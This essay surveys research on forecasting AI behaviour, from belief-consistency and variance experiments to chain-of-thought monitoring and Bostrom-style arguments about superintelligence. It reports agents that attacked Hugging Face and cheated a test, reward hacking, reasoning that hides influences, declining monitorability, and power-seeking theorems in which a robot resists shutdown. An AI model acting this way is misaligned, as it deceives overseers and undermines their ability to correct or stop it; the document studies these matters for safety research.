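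A model can therefore be at least as good as another at every task, and better at some, yet still do worse in use. Suppose two models can do all arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model can only do arithmetic will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. If he assumes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it will be wrong a third of the time.

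The evidence about mistakes with serious consequences is weak. The best and worst scores in the last column of the full comparison differ by only 0.013, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The models are also several generations old now. Participants saw only one answer from a model they couldn't identify, whereas regular users see hundreds. But the study collected forecasts from people who didn't yet know the result, which few experiments on language models seem to do.

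### One belief behind many answers

An observer can ask a model about the case at hand instead of extrapolating from unrelated questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested how much an observer could learn this way, in an experiment based on the intentional stance. If a model acts on a belief, the probability it gives to a fact should alone be enough to predict every answer that depends on that fact.

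The study tested nine models in three settings, with 500 cases in each. In the medical setting, a model reads a patient's profile and decides whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the enemies hidden among them, and decides whether to vote out a certain player. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and makes decisions that depend on which of two groups had the higher average result.

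Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, and one asked for a plain decision. The other 12 consisted of four decisions, each worded in three ways that are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best result on average. The table shows the medical versions, and what a consistent model would do if it gave the patient a 15 per cent chance of having the disease:

| Test if the chance of disease is at least | Points won on a bet if the patient is ill (1 lost if not) | Cost of a missed case, compared with a needless test | Test, or take the bet, at 15%? |
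|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | No |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | No |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | Yes |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | Yes |

Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's belief *z* from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and they estimate *α* and *β* from other cases. Because *β* has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some restriction like this, one number could encode any behaviour at all, and calling it a belief would explain nothing.

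For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. This means when a model gave different answers in two cases, the predictions put those cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability.

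The belief also carried over to new situations. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the three settings and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three wordings. Their predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got much worse for weaker ones. The wording itself also affected weaker models, which often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made the equivalent medical decision. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

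An observer may not need all those answers. With the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

On this measure, more capable models are easier to predict, which is the opposite of what Sutskever's hypothesis suggests. The result is consistent with Vinge's principle because the model does the difficult part, estimating the probability, for the observer. Someone with no medical training could not work out a patient's probability of kidney disease herself. But if the model tells her it is 15 per cent, she can correctly expect the model to order a test at a threshold of 10 per cent but not at 20. Her prediction depends on the model reporting the same belief that it acts on, and a model with a reason to mislead her might report a different one.

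The experiment also favoured the observer in other ways. Every unknown was a yes-or-no fact, every decision stood alone, and 12 of the 13 decision prompts gave either the stakes or a probability threshold, so the observer had little need to infer a goal. The observer was a statistical procedure fitted to hundreds of the model's earlier answers, and a person might do worse. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work the question of whether beliefs predict behaviour equally well in multi-step tasks.

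### Errors that change from run to run

Longer tasks are where another group found models becoming less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. If a model picks the same wrong option every time, all of its error is bias. Much of the error is variance if it picks a different option on each run, so an observer who has seen one failure knows little about the next.

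Hägele and his co-authors tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts still had less consistent errors, although they were right about as often as the shorter ones.

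The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, where networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably over many steps. They expect the failures of advanced AI systems on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

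Critics attacked both the measure and this forecast. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model can have a very high error-incoherence while making almost no errors. A yes-or-no question shows how. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, measure error by squared distance from 1, and suppose that the model is wrong with probability *e* on each run. Then

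$$\text{Bias}^2 = e^2 \qquad \text{Variance} = e(1-e) \qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = 1-e$$

On a single question of this kind, the model's error-incoherence equals its accuracy. It is 0.5 if the model is wrong half the time, and rises to 0.9 if the model improves until it is wrong only one time in ten. Over a whole exam, error-incoherence is high when the model's errors are occasional slips and low when it gets certain questions wrong every time.

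RobertM also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. Someone replying on behalf of the paper concedes that the word "coherence" confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for superintelligence. In a longer reply in the same discussion, one of the researchers accepts that the relation to model size is complex but says the result about length is extremely robust.

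*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that result's meaning, because a long argument may be able to make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from the questions rather than from a failing in the models. This is a fair objection to a theory of why models fail, but whatever causes the variation, a forecaster should be less sure that a model would give the same answer again if it has reasoned for unusually long about a question.

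Another experiment in the paper comes closer to testing Sutskever's claim. Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, which control how much a model can reason before answering. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So although unusually long reasoning is a warning sign, letting a model reason more didn't generally make its answers more erratic.

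Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each question helped much more. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. The average of 32 answers is therefore far easier to predict than any one of them. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

### How both findings can hold

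More capable models can be easier to predict even if a larger share of their error is random. Suppose a weaker model has an error of 0.40, of which 30 per cent is variance, and a stronger one has an error of 0.10, of which 60 per cent is variance. Variance makes up twice the share of the stronger model's error but is only half as large (0.06 rather than 0.12), so the stronger model's answers vary less.

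The two groups also compared different things. Hägele and his co-authors compared repeated answers to one question, whereas concordance compares answers across many cases. A model might give one patient a probability between 2 and 6 per cent and another between 50 and 70 per cent, depending on the run. Its answers vary, but it is easy to predict which patient it is more likely to send for a test.

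Smolin and Wilder traced about half of this variation within a case to the reasoning a model wrote before answering. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every setting, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. A run's answers tended to agree with the belief it had reached in its reasoning, but another run of the same model might reach a different belief.

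An observer should therefore take her evidence from the run she wants to predict. When Smolin and Wilder used answers from a different run on the same case, their predictions were still better than chance but generally less accurate, sometimes much less. A hospital that asked a model about a patient on Monday could expect a similar assessment from a new run on Tuesday, but in a borderline case the decision might differ.

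Neither experiment tests the kind of surprise that Sutskever described. People couldn't predict AlphaGo's 37th move because it was better than the moves they could find, and it would have surprised them just as much if AlphaGo had played it on every run. In the kidney cases, the observer learned the model's view by asking for it. If she had to predict it from the patient's profile alone, a large enough gap in skill would guarantee mistakes, as it did for the student predicting the machine's examination answers.

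### Training one model to forecast another

Running a model many times shows how consistent it is but takes a lot of computing power. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained "behavior forecasters" to predict a model's future answers from a single run. A forecaster receives the question and the model's written reasoning and answer, then makes its prediction in one pass through its own network, without writing any reasoning.

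The forecasters learned to predict two things. The first was how often the model would give the same answer if run again. For example, if seven of the model's nine other runs agreed with the observed answer, the correct forecast was 7/9. The second was how much the answer depended on each part of the question. To find the correct values, the researchers removed one part at a time and measured how much less often the model gave its original answer.

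Levy and his co-authors tested this on mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles. They compared the forecasters with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The trained forecasters were more accurate on both tasks and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Removing the written reasoning from the forecasters' input made them less accurate. The reasoning must therefore contain clues to the model's behaviour that both larger models missed.

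The results also show that a predictor doesn't always need to be more capable than the model it predicts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are far more capable than the 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter models they were trying to predict, but they lacked experience of how those models usually behave. Chess engines also predicted weak human players' moves poorly until researchers trained Maia on human games.

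A forecaster has drawbacks as a way to help people predict an AI. It starts as a copy of the model it predicts, so a forecaster for a very large model would also be very large. It has to be trained on thousands of earlier runs, and its predictions may fail in a situation unlike any of them. A forecaster trained on two of the three kinds of problem needed some further training before it worked on the third. Its output is only a number, so someone who learns that a model has a 78 per cent chance of repeating its answer doesn't learn what the model is trying to do. Levy and colleagues assume that people read the reasoning in the same untrained way as GPT-5.4 and Claude, but they didn't test any people.

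### What written reasoning reveals

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is the most direct evidence human observers have of its intentions, because it may state a plan before the model carries it out. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, Kahn (2026) reports that the policy specialist Peter Wildeford is concerned about losing the chain of thought, and that he thinks it was one of the only ways to reconstruct the Hugging Face incident. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, a 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

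Levy and colleagues collect evidence that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. In some studies, researchers planted a hint in a question, and the hint changed the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In others, they altered the written steps, and the final answer often stayed the same. Some models reached correct answers through text that nobody could understand. Two of the studies found that more capable models don't necessarily give more faithful accounts of their reasoning.

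Written reasoning is still useful, because a model often has to use it. An ordinary language model produces each new piece of text in a single pass through its layers, then feeds that text back in to produce the next piece. A plan that takes many steps to work out will therefore usually leave some trace in the text, though a hint that only tips the model towards one option may not.

Newer designs weaken this link. In a looped transformer, part of the network feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything, so some of the reasoning consists of numbers that people can't read. Kahn reports that such designs can perform as well as ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, which gives companies a strong reason to adopt them.

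OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning, and that this monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to the design. He and other OpenAI researchers also countered that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

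OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra's monitorability (how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions) was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The overview doesn't attribute the decrease to Astra's looped design, and Astra also differs from Sol in training and abilities.

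The finding comes largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI tries to make the model misbehave, so it doesn't show that Astra's reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it acts more in line with what its developers and users want. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

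These two results are hard to interpret together. If the system that raised the flags relied on the model's written reasoning, as OpenAI's internal monitoring partly does, some of the improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. The improvement could also be entirely real. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its reasoning.

An experimenter can test a model's stated intention against its behaviour. Suppose a model writes that it is searching a folder for a customer's invoice. The experimenter can run it again with the invoice already attached to the request. If the model was searching only for the invoice, it should now leave the folder alone. If it still searches, it was probably looking for something else or searching out of habit. This is roughly the test for intention that Ward and his co-authors proposed, and it doesn't depend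 on believing what the model writes. Because models vary from run to run, the experimenter would have to repeat the test many times.

### Looking inside the network

Looped reasoning is recorded in the network's internal activity rather than in text. If researchers could interpret that activity, they might learn a model's beliefs and plans without relying on its self-reports. Researchers have already found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, along with some new ones that grandmasters could learn.

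Smolin and Wilder suggest that tests of behaviour can show researchers what to look for inside a model. If a model's decisions imply that it gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease, researchers can search for a pattern of activity that corresponds to that estimate. They can then change the patient's profile and check whether the pattern and the decisions change together. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief must take any particular form inside a network.

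The comparison by Levy and colleagues suggests that simple internal measurements won't be enough to predict a model's behaviour. Two of the measurements they tried were how strongly a model's final answer draws on each part of the question and how much probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Both predicted its future behaviour less well than the trained forecasters did. These measurements are taken when the model answers, so they can miss much of what happened during thousands of words of reasoning.

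The forecasters also did worse when the researchers trained only a small add-on to interpret the copied network's activity than when they trained the whole copy. A simple reading of a model's activity therefore seems unable to recover all the information the model contains about what it will do.

Goals would be harder to find than beliefs. Researchers can check a supposed belief about kidney disease against hundreds of decisions. But if a model would pursue a goal only in a rare situation, such as when nobody can switch it off, they can't check whether they have identified that goal correctly until the situation arises or they simulate it convincingly.

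## What can be forecast about a superintelligence

Experiments on present models can't show what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has one to test. Forecasters have to argue from more general facts, such as who will build it, what almost any superintelligence would need, and what physics allows.

### The 1998 discussion

Five years after Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson arranged a debate about it. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about the idea rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate by email followed. Vinge observed in his replies that the most frequent criticism was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

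Nick Bostrom, one of the critics, pointed out that technology might accelerate enormously, and superintelligence might arrive, without the future becoming unpredictable. He also objected that if people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, they can't know how their present choices will affect it, so they have no reason to try to make it go well.

Bostrom made three forecasts of his own. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable from economic rationality. He also expected the world to end up reflecting the values a superintelligence's builders had given it, because the superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world.

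The forecast about competition doesn't require knowing what any competitor wants. Suppose that ten machines sell computing power, and one uses twice as much electricity as it needs. It will lose customers to the other nine, so a few years later most machines in the market won't waste electricity. But competition also makes it harder to predict which machine will get what it wants, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one machine, with no competitors.

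Bostrom called his forecast about values the track hypothesis. Each set of values the builders might plausibly have corresponds to an end state containing as much as possible of whatever those values favour. Once events are on the track towards one of these end states, they continue until they reach it. A forecaster would then have to choose among a fairly small number of tracks. Bostrom admitted that this might not tell her much. Even if she knew a machine would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, she might be unable to calculate which physical structures would do that, or to imagine what they would feel.

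In his own comment, Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison between people and goldfish. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already have sciences that describe many possible kinds of mind. If superior minds required new concepts, he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop or learn them. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". His argument about concepts is close to Deutsch's later position and has the same weakness, since a person may be able to follow every step of an explanation without understanding the whole.

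The comparison with animals may still leave room for forecasts. In an email debate about whether people could understand "posthumans" (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that insects predict people fairly well at the level of detail that matters to them. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, including the people who sometimes try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive alongside us. Finney concluded that people could likewise expect to predict a few simple things about far superior minds.

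His argument shows that a creature can predict some of what a superior mind does without understanding it. But insects succeed because natural selection has removed the ones whose instincts failed. Their instincts still fail when people do something new, such as spraying a kitchen with insecticide. People would have no such history with a superintelligence and might not survive many mistakes.

Vinge weakened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to find a milder view more plausible. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with the rest of the mind supplying extraordinarily good "intuition". Hanson wrote to the email list that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable".

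### Prediction from what the builders want

The track hypothesis assumes that builders can give a machine the values they choose. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made this assumption explicit and described two other ways to predict a superintelligence, which he repeated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He needed them because an observer can't work out a machine's goal from its intelligence. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

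If designers can build a machine that stably pursues a goal they choose, an observer who knows that goal can predict that the machine will pursue it, perhaps even before the machine exists. Bostrom adds that a more intelligent machine would be more resourceful in pursuing the goal, so this kind of forecast wouldn't get worse as machines improved.

Deep Blue's programmers met this condition because they wrote the procedure it used to compare moves, but the developers of language models don't meet it. A language model is a network with a vast number of adjustable values. Training first adjusts these values to make the network better at predicting text. Developers then set the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the values again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They choose the texts, the tasks and the scoring rules, but any goal the model acquires is a by-product of training.

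Models with different goals can get the same scores in training. Suppose developers score a model's programs by running tests on them. A model whose goal is to write programs that work will score well, but so will one whose goal is only to pass the tests. Training can favour the first model only if programs that pass the tests but don't work sometimes score lower. The developers may not know which goal their model has.

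OpenAI, for example, wanted the agents that attacked Hugging Face to follow the rules of their test, but one of its training runs had reinforced cheating. Such attacks were much rarer under the set-up used for ChatGPT, so knowing what developers want does help predict what a model will do, especially in the conditions they have prepared it for. It is a poor way to predict what a superintelligence will do, because a superintelligence could do things that no earlier model had been able to try.

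The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggests in *Instrumental Divergence* that, even if intelligence is compatible with any desire, a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any other particular thing. Someone who knows how developers trained the machine would then know something about its goal, though perhaps not enough to predict what it would do with much greater power.

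### A mind copied from a human

A machine might also inherit its goals from a person. Bostrom considers a detailed simulation of a particular human brain, which might keep that person's motives even after engineers had made it superintelligent. Forecasters could then predict its goals from what they know about people in general, and perhaps from interviews with the person's friends.

Bostrom urges caution, because copying the brain or enhancing the copy could corrupt its values. A faithful copy that only ran faster would have what Vinge called weak superhumanity. He noted in the email debate that such minds "would not become much greater within themselves". Their friends might still recognise them. Engineers who wanted a mind with new kinds of thought would have to change the copy, and each change would make the original person a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

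Even a perfect copy would be in a situation the original had never faced. A schoolteacher's friends may have seen how she treats her pupils and neighbours, but not what she would do with the power to run a country. People have not been good at predicting how others will handle great power.

Nobody has yet copied a human brain in this way. Language models learn from human writing, which is a weaker form of inheritance. A model can imitate what people write without sharing their motives for writing it, just as an actor can deliver a murderer's lines without wanting to kill anyone. Further training then changes the model's behaviour.

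### Subgoals that would serve most goals

Bostrom's remaining method doesn't require knowing a machine's final goal. Some subgoals, called convergent instrumental goals, are useful for almost any final goal, so a forecaster can expect a capable agent to adopt them. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea in two 2008 papers. Omohundro wrote of "basic drives", tendencies that will be present in advanced AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without having a drive to do so. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, for example, although doing so helps them achieve most of their other aims.

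He lists five such goals:

| Subgoal | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-preservation** | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy or successor would do the work just as well |
| **Keeping its final goal** | An agent with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one | Others will cooperate only if it adopts a goal they trust |
| **Better thinking** | Better decisions make success more likely | It can rely on expert advice, or thinking costs too much |
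| **Better technology** | It gets more of what it wants from the same materials | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
| **More resources** | Matter, energy and computers are useful for most projects | It lacks cheap ways to obtain them, or rivals already have them |

Modest goals can create the same subgoals. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but a machine that maximised expected utility and had nothing better to do would keep checking.

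Bostrom thinks this method becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they get better at recognising what would help them. But he says a superintelligence might pursue these subgoals by "extremely clever but counterintuitive plans", perhaps using physics that people haven't discovered. We could therefore expect it to seek resources but not know which ones it would seek or how it would get them.

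The Hugging Face agents partly fit this account. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information, and most of the attackers apparently wanted to learn how the test would score them, though they didn't need to know. The theory predicts what would be useful for an agent to seek, but an agent with false beliefs may seek something else.

### Options kept open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put part of Bostrom's argument in mathematical form. They represent the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. They then ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

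Here is a small example of the idea. A garden robot's owner is about to switch it off. The robot can let her, or it can stay on and then either mow the lawn or water the flowers. It cares only about which of these three outcomes occurs, and it never values two of them equally. There are six ways to rank the outcomes:

| Outcome the robot ranks first | Number of rankings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|
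| **Switched off** | 2 | Let her switch it off |
| **Mown lawn** | 2 | Stay on |
| **Watered flowers** | 2 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six rankings. None of them mentions survival, and the robot doesn't have to value staying on for its own sake. It just has more outcomes to choose from if it stays on. If it could do *n* different jobs after staying on, then the share of rankings for which staying on is best would be

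$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which comes to 90 per cent for nine jobs.

The general proof relies on symmetry. Take any goal for which being switched off is best, and swap the values of "switched off" and "mown lawn". The result is a goal for which staying on is best. Every goal that favours the switch therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one of the theorems of Turner and his co-authors in these terms. If the futures available from state *s* contain a copy of the futures available from state *s′*, then

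$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) \;\ge_{\text{most}}\; \text{Power}(s', \gamma)$$

Power here means, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible goals. *γ* measures how much the agent cares about later rewards compared with earlier ones. "Most" means that the inequality holds for most reward functions. A related theorem shows that moving to the state with more options also tends to be the best action.

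The word "tends" can mislead because here it refers to how many goals favour an action, not how likely a real machine is to have one of those goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, most possible sequences of letters are nonsense, but a book probably isn't, because authors don't choose letters at random. If the robot's makers had successfully trained it to accept being switched off, it would have one of the two less common rankings, and the theorem would give no reason to expect otherwise.

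### How much follows

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a machine's desires are random, and asks what an observer could then predict. Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, assigns a value to every way the world might turn out, and an observer who learns some of these values learns nothing about the others. If Sia has to make a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize every computer on Earth and the other is to dance the Macarena.

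The result differs from the garden robot's because Sia chooses only once. If the robot stays on, it can later pick whichever job it prefers. If its only choice were between being switched off and mowing the lawn, each would be the preferred option in three of the six rankings. Gallow also allows Sia to care about how an outcome is reached. She might want many digits of π and still prefer not to interrupt her calculations to take over the world.

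When Sia can make further choices later, Gallow finds the same bias that Turner and colleagues found. In a game called Take or Wait?, Sia can accept today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, the first is her favourite one time in five, so she will wait four times in five. With more prizes, she is even more likely to wait.

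But an option that leads to more choices later can also carry a higher risk of death. Gallow describes another game in which Sia can take a safe option and stop, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop.

This example assumes that Sia's values for different outcomes are unrelated, so she might love being alive after three rounds of roulette and hate being alive after two. Real agents probably value similar outcomes similarly. If Sia cared only whether she ended up alive or dead, and preferred being alive, she would stop at once. And if she had many projects that she could pursue only while alive, most goals would give her reason to stop. Gallow has shown that keeping options open doesn't guarantee self-preservation,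 but the example is a poor model of an agent that needs to survive to do its work.

Gallow finds two other biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose *a* or *b*, or change them so that she is certain to choose *a*. Two of the three possible results require keeping her desires, so if each result is equally likely to be the one she values most, she will keep them two times in three.

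*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rational agents must preserve their goals. An agent that gives up its goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what the goal requires. This is a good objection to the claim that changing one's goal is irrational, but it is less damaging to the forecast that a superintelligence will preserve its goals. An agent deciding whether to change its goal will judge the results by its current goal, and by that standard the change will usually look bad.

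Whether an agent will pursue something useful also depends on how hard it is to get. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates Bostrom's claim that having certain things would help an agent achieve its goal from his claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire a dairy company would make her late.

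Gallow argues that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence such as Sia could acquire resources at negligible cost is assuming something about her desires. This argument is only partly convincing. Sia might dislike taking over companies however good at it she became, but greater ability would usually reduce the time and materials she needed, which matter for many goals.

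*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the convergence thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because such an agent could gain far more from seeking power than an agent without that chance. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that a machine would seek power if she can first show that it could easily get nearly all of it.

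### Limits from physics

In the 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, whatever a machine's goals are. Under Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. Physicists have no evidence that signals can be sent into the past and several reasons to think they can't. If they can't, nothing a superintelligence on Earth does today can affect the nearest star beyond the Sun for at least four years.

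People can discover such limits long before they know what the technology will look like. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics rules out any machine that can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen also mentions a proof that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a mathematical problem called Succinct Circuit Value.

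Vinge once suggested that after the singularity, machines could achieve any goal that people could state and objectively measure. He later accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could achieve, but warned another commenter that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions.

Earlier scientists made mistakes of this kind. In the 1860s, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had almost certainly been shining for less than 500 million years. It is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin didn't know about nuclear fusion, and none of the energy sources he considered could have kept the Sun shining for longer.

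However, fusion didn't overturn the law of conservation of energy, which Kelvin had also relied on. He went wrong because he assumed his list of energy sources was complete. The medieval observer who thinks nobody could cool a house below the temperature of the river makes the same mistake. A limit is more reliable when it follows from a law tested in many different conditions. Even when physicists replace such a law, the new one usually gives almost the same results wherever they had tested the old one, as Einstein's theory does for slow-moving objects.

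Reliable limits such as the speed of light leave many questions open, including whether a machine will build hospitals or weapons. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, since they can hardly forecast this today.

In the same discussion, the philosopher Max More proposed a limit on speed instead. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would often need the cooperation of slower people and organisations. If a research project takes 100 days of thinking and 100 days of waiting for plants to grow, a mind that thought instantly would still need 100 days, so it would only double the project's speed. Finney thought that simulations much larger and more detailed than a human mind could manage might greatly speed up progress. But simulations could replace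 an experiment only where people or machines already knew enough to simulate it accurately, so More's limit probably applies most strongly to research on things that nobody understands yet.

### What the empty sky suggests

Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would expand into space can be roughly tested, because other civilisations may already have built one. In his 2012 paper, he argues that once a machine can build a probe that copies itself, it can reach a large part of the universe with few resources beyond those needed for the first probe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it, or computers to work out how to run it better.

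Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and more than ten billion years old. Probes moving at half the speed of light could cross it in 200,000 years, and even with long stops they would need only a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of such probes. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, which asks why we see no evidence of other civilisations if there ought to be many.

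Vinge suggested that advanced civilisations might be so strange that we cannot interact with them. Bostrom disagreed because he expected them to spread visibly. Vinge conceded in his reply that a better explanation was that intelligent species tend to destroy themselves.

If many civilisations in our galaxy had built superintelligences, and superintelligences nearly always expanded in ways we could see, we would probably have seen signs of them. We haven't, which is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which. If intelligent life is extremely rare, Bostrom could still be right about what a superintelligence would do. The evidence is also biased, because if expanding machines had used up the Earth's materials long ago, nobody would be here to look for them. The Fermi paradox therefore gives forecasters little reason to change their minds about how a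 superintelligence on Earth would behave.

### Predicting catastrophe from an unpredictable machine

Some people who say that nobody can predict a superintelligence also predict that it would be a disaster. This seems inconsistent, because if we can't foresee its plans, it is unclear how anyone can know that they would end badly. Hanson made a similar complaint in 1998, pointing out that Vinge called the future unknowable and then speculated about it anyway.

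Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states the outcome they expect, that some endpoints are easier to predict than the paths that lead to them. A weaker chess player, for example, can expect to lose without knowing how. Someone can be sure of the result while unsure of every step, so the charge of contradiction fails.

But the chess player knows what her opponent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares can't rely on a known goal in the same way, because the machine they are forecasting doesn't exist. One alternative is to rely on convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom argues that a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove possible threats. People could be a threat, and their bodies and cities are made of matter the machine could use. If the same is true for nearly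 every goal the machine might have, a forecaster can predict the disaster without knowing which one it has.

Critics reply that nobody has shown this is true of the goals real machines will have. Gallow concludes that the biases from random desires offer, at best, weak support for Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. These biases make some choices more likely than others without making any particular choice likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow wants researchers to find out what desires future AI systems are likely to have, instead of relying on argument alone.

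Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a machine might want power, but not enough to exterminate anyone for it. Countries also seek power, but they don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about their competitors' people.

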